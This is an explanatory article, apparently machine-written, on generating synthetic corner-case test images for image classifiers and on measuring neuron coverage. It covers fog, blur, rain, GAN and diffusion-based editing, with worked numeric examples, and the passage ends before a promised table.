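# Synthetic corner cases for image classifiers: image transformations, neuron coverage and robustness

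## What is a synthetic corner case, and what is it used for?

A synthetic corner case is a test image made by altering an existing one to learn how an image-recognition network behaves in a rare condition such as fog or heavy rain. The existing image is called the seed image, and the rule that alters it is called a transformation. A transformation might add fog, or blur or darken the image, but the object in it stays the same, and so does the right answer. Several groups took up the method in 2017, most of them for road scenes, because a car that misreads a sign in fog is dangerous and photographs of signs in fog are scarce.

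"Corner case" is a loose term that ordinarily means an input that is rare or unusual but possible, and on which a system may fail. Researchers on automated driving usually define it relative to the training data, the images the network learned from. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes corner cases as unexpected situations that conventional methods often miss because nothing like them occurred in training. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) formally defines a corner case as an image x with label y for which P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. An unfamiliar animal on the road is a corner case by this definition, and so is a familiar road in fog if the training images all show clear weather. Fog stops being a corner case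 once the training set contains enough of it. The looser sense is more useful for testing, because a network may still fail in fog after training on it.

### What the network computes

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign". Its working parts are neurons, small computing units that stand in layers. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. With the most common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, this comes to

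activation = max(0, bias + Σ weight × input).

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example network with two inputs and no biases. For the input (0, 1), a neuron with weights 4 and 1 has the activation 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Another neuron in the same layer has weights 0 and −2, which give −2. The ReLU changes this to 0, so the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer. The last layer has one neuron per label, and the classifier returns the label whose neuron has the largest value.

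Networks for images also contain convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. A 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 5 × 5 image in nine positions, so it produces a 3 × 3 grid of results, called the feature map. One kernel may respond to edges of a certain slant, and its feature map shows where those edges are. Deeper layers combine these maps to detect larger parts, such as wheels or headlights.

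A network learns its weights from labelled images. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right labels, and an optimiser shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The developers keep two further sets of labelled images separate. They use the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and they hold out the test set until the end. Accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out that this procedure assumes all three sets are representative samples of the problem.

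### Why a good test score is a poor guide to fog

Even where that assumption holds, it helps little with rare conditions, because a representative sample contains few examples of them. *BDD100K* (2018), a large collection of driving images from several American cities, includes weather tags. According to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), 130 of BDD100K's 69,863 labelled training images and 13 of its 10,000 validation images are tagged "foggy". If each validation image required a single right-or-wrong answer, a network that failed only on the foggy ones, and on all of them, would score 99.87%.

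Reporting the foggy images separately does not solve the problem, because there are too few of them. Even if a model gets all 13 right, its error rate in fog could still be about one in five at the usual 95% confidence level. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) compares detectors on BDD100K's clear, rainy and snowy images but leaves out natural fog because results on 13 images could not be representative. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) builds a classification set by cutting single objects out of BDD100K pictures, which yields 36 fog images for training, 12 for validation and 6 for testing. Each test image therefore accounts for almost 17 percentage points of the accuracy in fog.

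The problem gets worse when the network is used somewhere foggier than where its training images were taken. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the training images and the images the network processes in use. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal it.

Some groups have photographed real fog, but the work is slow. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018), a study of segmentation (labelling every pixel), drew its test set of 16 dense-fog images from four long videos recorded for the study. An earlier set had 101 annotated images, but most of them show light fog. *ACDC* (2021), also a segmentation set, records every scene twice, once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once in normal conditions, partly because annotators needed the clear image to work out what the other contained. Tian, Jana and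 colleagues (2017), whose tool DeepTest looks for errors in networks that predict a steering angle, call manual collection prohibitively expensive as the number of conditions grows.

Software does the same job in bulk. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) used post-production effects to turn 14,700 images into 896,700, or 61 for every original. This method produces many images and allows controlled comparisons, such as the same sign at the same distance with and without rain. The images alone don't show whether simulated rain affects a network as real rain does.

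Synthetic corner cases are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are also altered images. The change in an adversarial example is slight, often too slight for a person to notice, and an optimiser has usually chosen it solely to make the network misclassify the image. A synthetic corner case may instead add fog, which is easy to see and occurs naturally.

### Who says what the right answer is?

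A newly generated image has no label. Software testers call this the oracle problem, a test oracle being any means of determining whether an output is right or wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, says that a human has to judge the output when no automatic oracle exists. Having people judge 896,700 images is not feasible, so testers use substitutes.

The simplest approach is to keep the seed's label. If the clear photograph shows a stop sign, so does the foggy one. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) does this for segmentation, reusing the pixel-level annotations of clear street scenes for their simulated foggy versions. The method takes little work, and the labels are exact as long as the transformation leaves the object recognizable. Extreme transformations can make the label unreliable. In the traffic-sign detection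 set just mentioned, the strongest of five levels makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see, so a label such as "stop" still describes the street but hardly describes what is visible in the image.

A metamorphic relation makes it possible to test a program without labels, by stating how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) illustrates this with sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2 and check that the results agree. For a classifier, the usual relation is that a foggy version of a picture gets the same label as the clear one. This works on unlabeled photographs, but a network that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign in both pictures still satisfies the relation. For steering, requiring equal outputs is too strict, because a car can safely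 take a slightly different angle. Tian and colleagues therefore allow some deviation, and they acknowledge that a narrow tolerance causes false alarms while a wide one misses real errors.

The remaining substitute is differential testing, in which the tester gives one image to several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to neural networks. If two classifiers return "stop" for the foggy sign and another returns "yield", at least one is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. If all of them make the same mistake, the test misses it. Pei and colleagues think this unlikely, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That seems optimistic for rare conditions, because the three networks they compared on each task had learned from the same dataset, and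 if a dataset has almost no fog in it, every network trained on it has the same gap.

### One foggy stop sign, three uses

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clear photograph of a stop sign, and a tester then adds fog to the photograph. The foggy image can serve three purposes, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as one.

A synthetic corner case can expose a failure. If the classifier wrongly labels the foggy picture "yield", the tester has a concrete error to show the developers. For this purpose, it doesn't matter how the tester found the picture. The tester may try two hundred densities of fog and keep the one that causes an error, just as a programmer may try any input that might crash a program.

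A synthetic corner case can also be one of many images used to compute a score. The tester chooses the fog in advance, applies it at the same strength to, say, a thousand signs, and reports the accuracy. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under a specified kind of change like this. Our stop sign affects the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the tester must not select it based on the network's answer. *CURE-TSR* (2017) tests traffic-sign classifiers this way and reports accuracy for each level of haze, rain, blur and other effects. Strong blur lowered the accuracy of every baseline method by at least 27%.

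The altered picture can also be added to the training set with the label "stop". Adding altered copies of training images is called data augmentation. For this use, how the network performs on other pictures after training matters far more than its current answer for this one.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Starting from 2,000 seed images, Pei and colleagues produced 1,969 images on which one well-known ImageNet classifier and the two others tested with it disagreed. This is not a 98% error rate, because an optimiser had searched for the disagreements. They also note that the number of failures is a poor measure of the search itself, since tiny changes to one failing image yield any number of further failures with the same cause. Conversely, a network with 95% accuracy on a thousand foggy signs could still fail on every stop sign, if stop signs make up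 no more than 5% of the set.

A network trained on a picture of a foggy stop sign may classify that picture correctly and still get the next foggy sign wrong. A picture used in training can also no longer serve as a test. Researchers who recorded real fog for segmentation checked their unlabelled images by hand and removed from the training sets any that resembled a test scene. Even when the training and test pictures differ, if the same fog program produced both, the score measures performance under a condition the network was trained on, which is no longer a corner case by Schmidt and colleagues' definition. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) separates the effects of altering training and test images, with one experiment that alters only the training images, another that alters only the test images, and a baseline that alters neither.

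### The analogy with code coverage

A tester looking for failures has to decide which images to make and when to stop. Programmers make similar decisions partly by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. If coverage is 70%, the tests have never run the other 30% of the lines and can't have revealed faults in them, so the programmer knows where to aim the next test. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only on one particular input value. Random testing will almost never try that value, but a coverage report shows which line hasn't run. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, since a line can work for one value and fail for another.

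Code coverage does not measure how well a neural network has been tested. A classifier's code is mostly multiplications and additions, and the same lines run whether the picture shows a stop sign or a cat. What the network has learned is stored in its weights. Pei and colleagues checked this on fifteen networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code of every network, and a single input was enough for most of them.

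Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is roughly the share of neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test input. On the same ten inputs, it ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%, which leaves room for a search to raise it. But coverage can rise without the tests getting any better at finding faults, so this range doesn't show that it is a good guide. Pei and colleagues also concede in a footnote that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular task, unlike a line of code, which a programmer wrote for a particular purpose. This weakens the analogy, because it is less clear what a tester has missed when a neuron stays inactive.

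## How are fog, rain, blur and other changes put into an image?

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Every transformation works by changing these numbers. The simplest need one addition per pixel, while the most elaborate use a neural network to redraw the scene. In the green channel of a photographed stop sign, the red paint has a low value, say 60, and the white letters have a high one, say 220. The gap of 160 makes the word readable, and most of the changes below shrink that gap.

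### Brightness and contrast

To change the brightness, a tester adds a constant b to every pixel value p. To change the contrast, the tester multiplies by a constant g:

brightness: p′ = p + b

contrast: p′ = g · p

Tian and colleagues, who test steering networks, vary b from 10 to 100 and g from 1.2 to 3.0. With b = 10 the paint becomes 70 and the letters 230, so the gap stays at 160. With b = 100 the letters would reach 320, but pixel values are capped at 255, so the gap shrinks to 95. At g = 1.2 the gap grows to 183, but at g = 3 the same cap reduces it to 75, so the strongest contrast setting makes the letters harder to read than in the original. All of these settings also brighten the picture, so none of them imitates dusk.

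Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, work with classifiers. They apply 15 corruptions at five severities to photographs from ImageNet, a large classification dataset, and call the result ImageNet-C. YAMLE, a software library, contains an adapted copy of their code. There the contrast corruption pulls each pixel towards the image's mean value:

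p′ = mean + c · (p − mean)

The factor c is 0.4 at severity 1 and 0.05 at severity 5. If the mean is 140, severity 1 turns pixel values of 60 and 220 into 108 and 172, and severity 5 turns them into 136 and 144. This lowers contrast, whereas Tian and colleagues raise it by multiplying by more than 1. Two papers that report results for "contrast" may therefore have tested opposite changes.

### Moving, stretching and turning the picture

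An affine transformation moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It computes a new position for the pixel at (x, y), measured from a corner of the image, using a matrix with two rows and three columns. The new x is the first row's first entry times x, plus its second entry times y, plus its third entry. The second row gives the new y in the same way.

| Change | First row | Second row | Range in Tian and colleagues |
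|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1, 0, tx | 0, 1, ty | 10 to 100 pixels both ways |
| Scaling | sx, 0, 0 | 0, sy, 0 | factor 1.5 to 6 |
| Horizontal shear | 1, s, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | s from −1.0 to −0.1 |
| Rotation by angle q | cos q, −sin q, 0 | sin q, cos q, 0 | 3 to 30 degrees |

A rotation by 30 degrees moves the pixel at (100, 40) to x = 100 × 0.866 − 40 × 0.5 = 66.6 and y = 100 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.866 = 84.6. The grid has no pixel at that position, so the software interpolates between neighbouring values, which softens the image slightly. A translation leaves an empty strip along two edges, and no camera produces such a strip.

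Tian and colleagues use these changes to imitate different camera angles and object movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *DeepRoad* that a camera on a car rarely records anything like them. This objection is stronger for steering than for classification, because people photograph objects from many angles.

The risk that a transformation makes the label wrong also depends on the task. A stop sign rotated by 30 degrees is still a stop sign, but the same rotation tilts the road in a steering network's input, and Tian and colleagues concede that the correct steering angle is then hard to define without looking at the picture. Large transformations can also invalidate a classification test. Enlarging an image sixfold in both directions while keeping the frame the same size leaves one thirty-sixth of the original picture in view, which may not include the sign.

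### Blur

Blurring convolves the image with a kernel, as a convolutional layer does, except that the tester chooses the kernel's weights rather than training them. The weights add up to 1 so that the overall brightness stays the same.

Suppose the kernel covers nine pixels at the left edge of a white letter, where each of the three rows reads 60, 60, 220. An averaging kernel gives every pixel the weight 1/9. The centre pixel, which was 60, becomes

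(6 × 60 + 3 × 220) / 9 = 113.

The kernel then moves one step to the right, where it covers three paint pixels and six letter pixels, which average 167. The pixel values across the edge now rise from 60 to 113, 167 and then 220, instead of jumping straight from 60 to 220.

A Gaussian kernel gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones. Each weight is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the pixel's distance from the centre and σ sets the width of the blur. A common 3 × 3 approximation has the rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), all divided by 16. At the edge of the letter, this kernel gives 100 instead of 113, so the blur is a little milder.

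Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, which spreads each point of light into a small disc, so the kernel is a disc of equal weights. In YAMLE's code, its radius is 3 to 10 pixels for the larger images. Motion blur places the weights along a line, and the code picks the line's angle at random. With three equal weights on a horizontal line, the upright edge of the letter again becomes 113, but a horizontal edge doesn't change because the pixels to its left and right have the same value. Side-to-side camera shake therefore smears the stem of the T but leaves the top of its crossbar sharp.

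Tian and colleagues class all their blurs as convolutions, but two of them, the median and bilateral filters, strictly are not. A median filter replaces a pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. At our edge that value is still 60, so the filter preserves the edge. A bilateral filter gives less weight to neighbours of a different colour, so its weights change from place to place. Both filters smooth out fine texture but keep outlines, and therefore imitate an out-of-focus lens poorly.

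The effect of a blur kernel depends on its size relative to the image. For Gaussian blur, the code in YAMLE uses σ from 1 to 6 on larger images but from 0.4 to 1 on images of 32 × 32 pixels, where a σ of 6 would remove almost all detail. How much blur an image can take before its label is no longer recognizable also depends on the class. A stop sign can still be recognized by its colour and eight-sided outline when the word is unreadable, but speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so the same blur can make it impossible to tell which limit a sign shows.

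These kernels apply the same blur to the whole image. In a real photograph, focus depends on distance, and when the camera moves forward, near objects smear more than far ones. Ignoring distance hardly matters for a close-up of a single sign, but it does matter for a street scene that extends far from the camera, and even more for fog.

### Fog without distance

Tian and colleagues make fog by stacking several Adobe Photoshop filters. They cite photo-editing tutorials for the method, including one on creating mist in landscape pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a dimmed original mixed with a kind of scrambled smoke. They say that when a network fails on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their fog and rain may not exactly match reality, since the position of the sun and the angle and size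 of the raindrops vary unpredictably.

Hendrycks and Dietterich blend in a random cloud instead. They make it with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing artificial landscapes and clouds. The algorithm starts from the corners of a square and gives its centre their mean value plus a random offset. It fills in the midpoints of the sides in a similar way, then repeats everything at half the spacing with smaller offsets. Large patches emerge first and finer wisps later, and every image gets its own cloud. On a scale from 0 to 1, the code in YAMLE then computes

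p′ = (p + c · n) · m / (m + c),

where n is the cloud's value at that pixel, m is the brightest value in the original image and c sets the strength. The fraction at the end scales the sum back into the permitted range. For larger images, c is 1.5 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5, and the offsets shrink more slowly at the higher severities, which makes the cloud rougher.

With m = 1, c = 1.5 and a medium cloud value of 0.5, the paint of the stop sign goes from 60 to about 100 and the letters go from 220 to about 165, so the gap between them shrinks from 160 to 64, or 40% of its original size. The gap between neighbouring pixels shrinks to about 40% in the rest of the picture too, because m / (m + c) is the same everywhere and the cloud varies little from one pixel to the next. A sign right in front of the camera therefore loses as much contrast as a building on the horizon, whereas in real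 fog the building would disappear long before the sign.

### Fog with distance

The scattering model accounts for this. Light from an object weakens on its way to the camera because droplets scatter part of it out of the line of sight. The same droplets scatter daylight into the line of sight, which lays a pale veil over the object. The model adds the two together:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

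J is the pixel's value in the clear photograph, and I is its value in the foggy one. A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

If the red paint has J = 60, the haze has a brightness of A = 220, and β = 0.02 per metre, then at 10 m, t = exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and the foggy value is 60 × 0.819 + 220 × 0.181 = 89. At 50 m, t = exp(−1) = 0.368 and the value is 161. The white letters are already as bright as the haze, so they stay at 220, and the gap between letters and paint shrinks from 131 at 10 m to 59 at 50 m. A filter that uses only the pixel value turns 60 into the same number at both distances. A random cloud can give the two signs different values, but only by chance, and the farther sign may well come out clearer.

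The coefficient β can be expressed as a visibility, which meteorologists define as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05. This distance is 2.996/β, so β = 0.02 gives a visibility of about 150 m. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* applies five values of β from 0.005 to 0.06 to street scenes for segmentation and detection, which correspond to visibilities from about 600 m down to 50 m.

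A tester can also calculate when the label stops being reasonable. The difference in pixel value between the paint and the letters is 160 · t. For a sign at 100 m, this is 22 when β = 0.02, so the letters are faint but present. When β = 0.06, it is 0.4, which is less than one step in pixel value, so rounding can erase the word. If that happens, it is unreasonable to count the network's answer as an error.

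The formula for this realistic fog needs a distance for every pixel, which ImageNet photographs don't include. The fog study uses Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded with a stereo camera. Each object appears in a slightly different position through the camera's two lenses, and the size of that shift gives its distance. The raw estimates contain large holes and gross errors. The program repairs them by dividing the image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fitting a flat plane to the depth values in each patch that has enough of them. Every remaining patch gets the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. A final filter smooths the transmission and is meant to preserve the outlines of objects.

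*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports that colour textures sometimes leaked into the transmission in the earlier version, and that its own version, which uses the hand-drawn outlines in Cityscapes, generally preserves the edges between near and far objects better. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, for which the exact depth is known. The paper judges this fog far more realistic, based on its own visual comparison, but the streets are artificial too.

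Even with perfect depth, fog looks wrong on a seed image with sharp shadows, and most Cityscapes images show clear skies. The fog study therefore selected finely annotated scenes with an overcast sky, in which the pixel used to estimate A really belonged to the sky. Of 3,475 scenes, 550 met both criteria. For a larger set of 20,000 images, the study skipped this selection and accepted lower quality in exchange for variety.

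The fog model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that A is the same across the image, which generally holds only by day, because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly at night. Applying the formula directly to the pixel values of an ordinary photograph is also an approximation, because the formula describes amounts of light and those values aren't proportional to light.

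### Rain and snow

Rain changes a photograph in several ways. Falling drops close to the camera leave bright streaks. Drops farther away are too small to show up individually, but together they act like thin fog. Water on the lens distorts and blurs parts of the view, wet roads darken and reflect lights, and heavy cloud dims the whole scene.

DeepTest draws rain as a group of lines over the picture. Zhang and colleagues criticise the result as too sharp, since a camera in the rain tends to get wet and its pictures are then likely to be blurred. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) simulates rain at a stated rate in millimetres per hour, for detection and segmentation. It combines a fog-like loss of contrast with sparse streaks whose appearance varies with the background. In a user study, the ratings for this rain were closer to those for real rain than the ratings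 for competing methods were.

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) reports several limitations of its simulation. The simulation draws a drop as a streak if it covers more than one pixel and treats it as fog otherwise, although the real transition is gradual. It also places streaks without regard to what is in the scene, so rain can appear under a bridge. On a single processor core, with unoptimised code, one Cityscapes image took about 7 seconds at 1 mm of rain per hour and about 125 seconds at 100 mm per hour. At the slower speed, a thousand images would take almost 35 hours.

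YAMLE's code simulates water on the lens with a transformation called "spatter". It generates random blobs, shades their edges and adds them to the picture in pale turquoise. At the two highest severities, the blobs are brown to represent mud. The code doesn't simulate how a real drop acts as a small lens and bends the view behind it.

Some of the remaining effects are easier to imitate than others. A tester can imitate dim light by subtracting a constant from the pixel values or multiplying them by a number below 1. A wet road is much harder, because the program would have to find the road and work out which lights it reflects. Snow poses the same problem. YAMLE's version of the ImageNet-C snow effect whitens the picture and overlays random specks smeared by motion blur, but it adds no snow to the ground. Zhang and colleagues point out that snow changes a road differently from the trees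 beside it, which no simple filter can reproduce.

### Learning the weather from photographs

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network should learn from examples how weather looks in an image. Their tool, DeepRoad, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones.

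DeepRoad adds snow to sunny pictures with an existing method called UNIT. UNIT learns from separate sets of sunny and snowy pictures, so it doesn't need photographs of the same street in both kinds of weather, which are scarce. It trains an encoder for each kind of weather, which compresses an image into a list of numbers, and a generator for each, which turns such a list back into an image. Both encoders use the same code, so a sunny street and the same street in snow should ideally yield the same list. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a picture with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snowy generator.

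Training uses three penalties. The first applies when an image changes more than slightly after passing through the encoder and generator for its own weather. The second applies when an image translated into the other weather fails to pass the discriminator. The third applies when an image translated from sun to snow and back doesn't match the original. This last requirement, called cycle consistency, makes the network less likely to discard the content of the scene.

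Zhang and colleagues took the snow from 1,000 frames of YouTube footage and the heavy rain from another 1,000, after removing by hand the frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. The sunny pictures were highway scenes from the Udacity driving dataset. They write that the results are hardly distinguishable from genuine photographs, and note that the generated rain scenes, like real ones, are less sharp. They support this with example pictures but no ratings by independent viewers.

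This method gives the tester little control, because it has no equivalent of β and the network reproduces the snow in its training footage. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* finds that GANs have trouble adding rain to images from a dataset they were not trained on, because they do not separate the rain from the general appearance of the scenes. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* that a later group added control over fog intensity to a GAN.

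A generator could also turn a 50 on a speed limit sign into an 80, because it redraws every pixel. A blur kernel can only make the sign illegible. A distant sign only a few pixels wide contributes very little to any of the three penalties, so they do little to prevent such a change. Cycle consistency applies to the image as a whole and doesn't guarantee that the part that determines the label is preserved.

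### Editing with diffusion models, and checking the result

Baresi and colleagues replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To produce a picture, it starts from noise and removes some of it at each step (30 steps in their setup), guided by a text prompt. Because such models are already trained on very large collections of images, the tester needs no footage of the desired weather and can type "dust storm" instead. They test lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator and compare three ways of editing the camera image.

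In instruction-editing, the model receives the picture and a command such as "change season to autumn". The tester can set how strongly the model follows the command and how closely it sticks to the original, but too much weight on the command distorts the road. In inpainting, a mask protects the road while the model repaints everything else. The simulator supplies the mask, so its outline is exact. Inpainting plus refinement adds a second model, which reworks the whole picture to blend the old road into the new surroundings, guided by a map of the edges in the original.

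The mask keeps the steering label valid, but it also keeps the new condition off the road, so a night scene still has a daylit road. Masking a sign in the same way to test a sign classifier would produce a clear sign in a foggy street. This would test the effect of the background but give little information about how the classifier handles foggy signs.

A diffusion model may widen a road or add a junction, so Baresi and colleagues check every edited image automatically. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and edited images, and a program scores the similarity of the two shapes from 0 to 1. The researchers discard any image that scores below 0.9, a threshold they chose after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. The check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under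 1% from plain inpainting, which leaves the road pixels unchanged.

To find out if the check works, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of them accepted by the program and half rejected, and asked if the road was the same. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted | 48 | 3 |
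| Program rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports an error rate of 3%, which is the three wrongly accepted images divided by all 87 pairs. A tester will care more about the share of accepted images that are bad, which is 3 out of 51, or about 6%. Neither figure includes the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were presumably the harder ones. Of the 36 rejected images, 16 were fine. Rejecting them wastes computing time but doesn't harm the test.

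The check only covers what the segmentation network marks. For a trial in simulated city traffic, Baresi and colleagues extended it to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. But a mask only shows where a traffic light is, not which lamp is lit. Similarly, an edit that changed a speed limit from 50 to 80 within the same round outline could score a perfect 1. For sign classification, the check would also need to compare what is on the sign.

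Adding bad weather to an image can change the correct driving action even when the road is the same. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain from their 52 conditions because a slippery road may call for different steering, though "winter" is still on their list. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that the steering angle should stay roughly the same in heavy snow. This problem does not arise when testing a classifier, because a stop sign on an icy road is still a stop sign, provided that snow has not covered it.

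People rated the images from inpainting with refinement as the most realistic and those from instruction-editing as the least, but instruction-editing caused the most failures. Under conditions far from the training images (dust storm, forest and night), Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network left its lane 66 times with instruction-editing, 7 times with inpainting and 4 times with inpainting with refinement. For a network based on a newer architecture, the vision transformer, the counts were much closer, at 21, 10 and 20. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lower realism of some images may itself cause failures, but they also note that these images are farther from the training data. The failure counts are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, so a method that finds more failures is not necessarily a better source of test images.

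Editing one image with the diffusion model took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds on a machine with two high-end graphics cards, which is too slow for a running simulation. Consecutive frames may also differ abruptly. The researchers therefore trained a small GAN to imitate the diffusion model for each combination of condition and editing method. Each GAN took over four hours of graphics-card time to train and edits an image in 12 milliseconds. Classifier tests use single photographs, so they usually don't need this step.

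### Choosing a method

| Method | What sets the strength | Realism | Cost | Main risk to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, affine changes | one or two numbers | good for small changes | negligible | clipped detail, object out of frame |
| Blur kernels | kernel size or σ | good for flat or distant scenes | negligible | fine detail such as digits disappears |
| Photoshop filters | settings without a physical unit | disputed | low | object hidden |
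| Cloud-noise fog | severity 1 to 5 | no effect of distance | low | object hidden, regardless of distance |
| Scattering model | visibility in metres | good by day with accurate depth | needs a depth map | distant objects vanish, at a calculable point |
| Rendered rain | millimetres per hour | rated above earlier methods | seconds to minutes per image | object hidden |
| GAN translation (DeepRoad) | the training footage | judged by eye | training for each kind of weather | generator alters content |
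| Diffusion editing | prompt and guidance settings | varies with the editing method | about 1 to 2 seconds on a graphics card | model alters content, so a check is necessary |

There is little reason to use an elaborate method for blur or exposure, because applying a kernel or multiplying pixel values is already close to what happens in a camera. The choice of method matters more for weather. Testing whether a classifier still recognises signs at a visibility of 100 m requires the scattering model, because only that model has a setting that corresponds to visibility in metres. Severity 3 of the ImageNet-C fog and the prompt "foggy" have no such equivalent. Those methods can still rank two classifiers against each other or reveal a failure worth examining. They also work on photographs without depth data, which make up most collections of labelled images.

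## What is neuron coverage, and how is it computed?

A tester can turn one photograph into hundreds by adding fog or blur, and neuron coverage is one way to decide which to keep. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on testing with coverage, the earliest from 2017. They found that testers use coverage to guide how they generate new inputs, to pick inputs worth labelling from a large unlabelled collection, and to judge how thorough a test set is.

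### The definition

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a test set activates. Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test images and out(n, x) the output of neuron n for image x. Then

NCov(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of elements in".

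The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has the symbol ∀ ("for all") where this one has "for at least one". Taken literally, it counts only the neurons that every test image activates, so adding an image could lower coverage but never raise it. This is clearly a slip, because elsewhere Pei and colleagues write that a neuron is covered if its output is above the threshold for at least one input, and their algorithm keeps a running record of the neurons activated so far. The two versions give the same result in their numerical example because it uses only one image, a picture of a red car, which activates five of the eight neurons. The misprint reappears in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020). *Identifying phase transitions in physical systems with neural networks* (2024) words the definition correctly and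 warns that definitions in the literature differ slightly.

### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations scaled to between 0 and 1. A tester has a photograph of a stop sign, a foggy copy and a blurred copy.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Foggy copy | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Blurred copy | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

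With t = 0.25, the seed activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4. The foggy copy activates neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 3 is already on the record, but neuron 2 is new, and coverage rises to 3/4. The blurred copy activates only neuron 1 and adds nothing. (The misprinted formula would give 2/4 for the seed, 1/4 for the seed and the foggy copy, and 0 for all three.)

With t = 0.5, the seed covers 1/4 of the neurons and the foggy copy raises this to 2/4. With t = 0, the seed alone covers 3/4 and the foggy copy adds nothing. Whether the foggy copy increases coverage therefore depends on the tester's choice of t.

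This calculation does not use the network's answers. Suppose the classifier correctly labels the foggy copy "stop" but mislabels the blurred copy "yield". At t = 0.25, a tester who keeps only the images that raise coverage would keep the foggy copy and discard the blurred one, which is the image that exposed an error.

Coverage can't fall as the test set grows, but it rises more and more slowly. Pei and colleagues measured it for LeNet-1, a 52-neuron classifier of handwritten digits. At t = 0.75, ten random test images activated 17 neurons (32.7%), and the other 9,990 images in the test set added only 13 more, for a total of 30 (57.7%). A tester can't tell from the coverage figure whether some unusual image would activate the remaining 22 or whether no image can.

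### The threshold

Raising the threshold can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. Pei and colleagues use t = 0 in their main search for failures, 0.25 when they measure how varied the generated images are, and 0.75 when they compare neuron coverage with code coverage. At this last and strictest setting, code coverage was 100% and neuron coverage was at most 33.1%, a gap that a lower threshold would have narrowed.

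To measure the size of this effect, Harel-Canada and colleagues computed the coverage of sets of 100 unaltered images on six image classifiers and two steering networks, at four thresholds. The table shows the results for three of the networks and the average of all eight.

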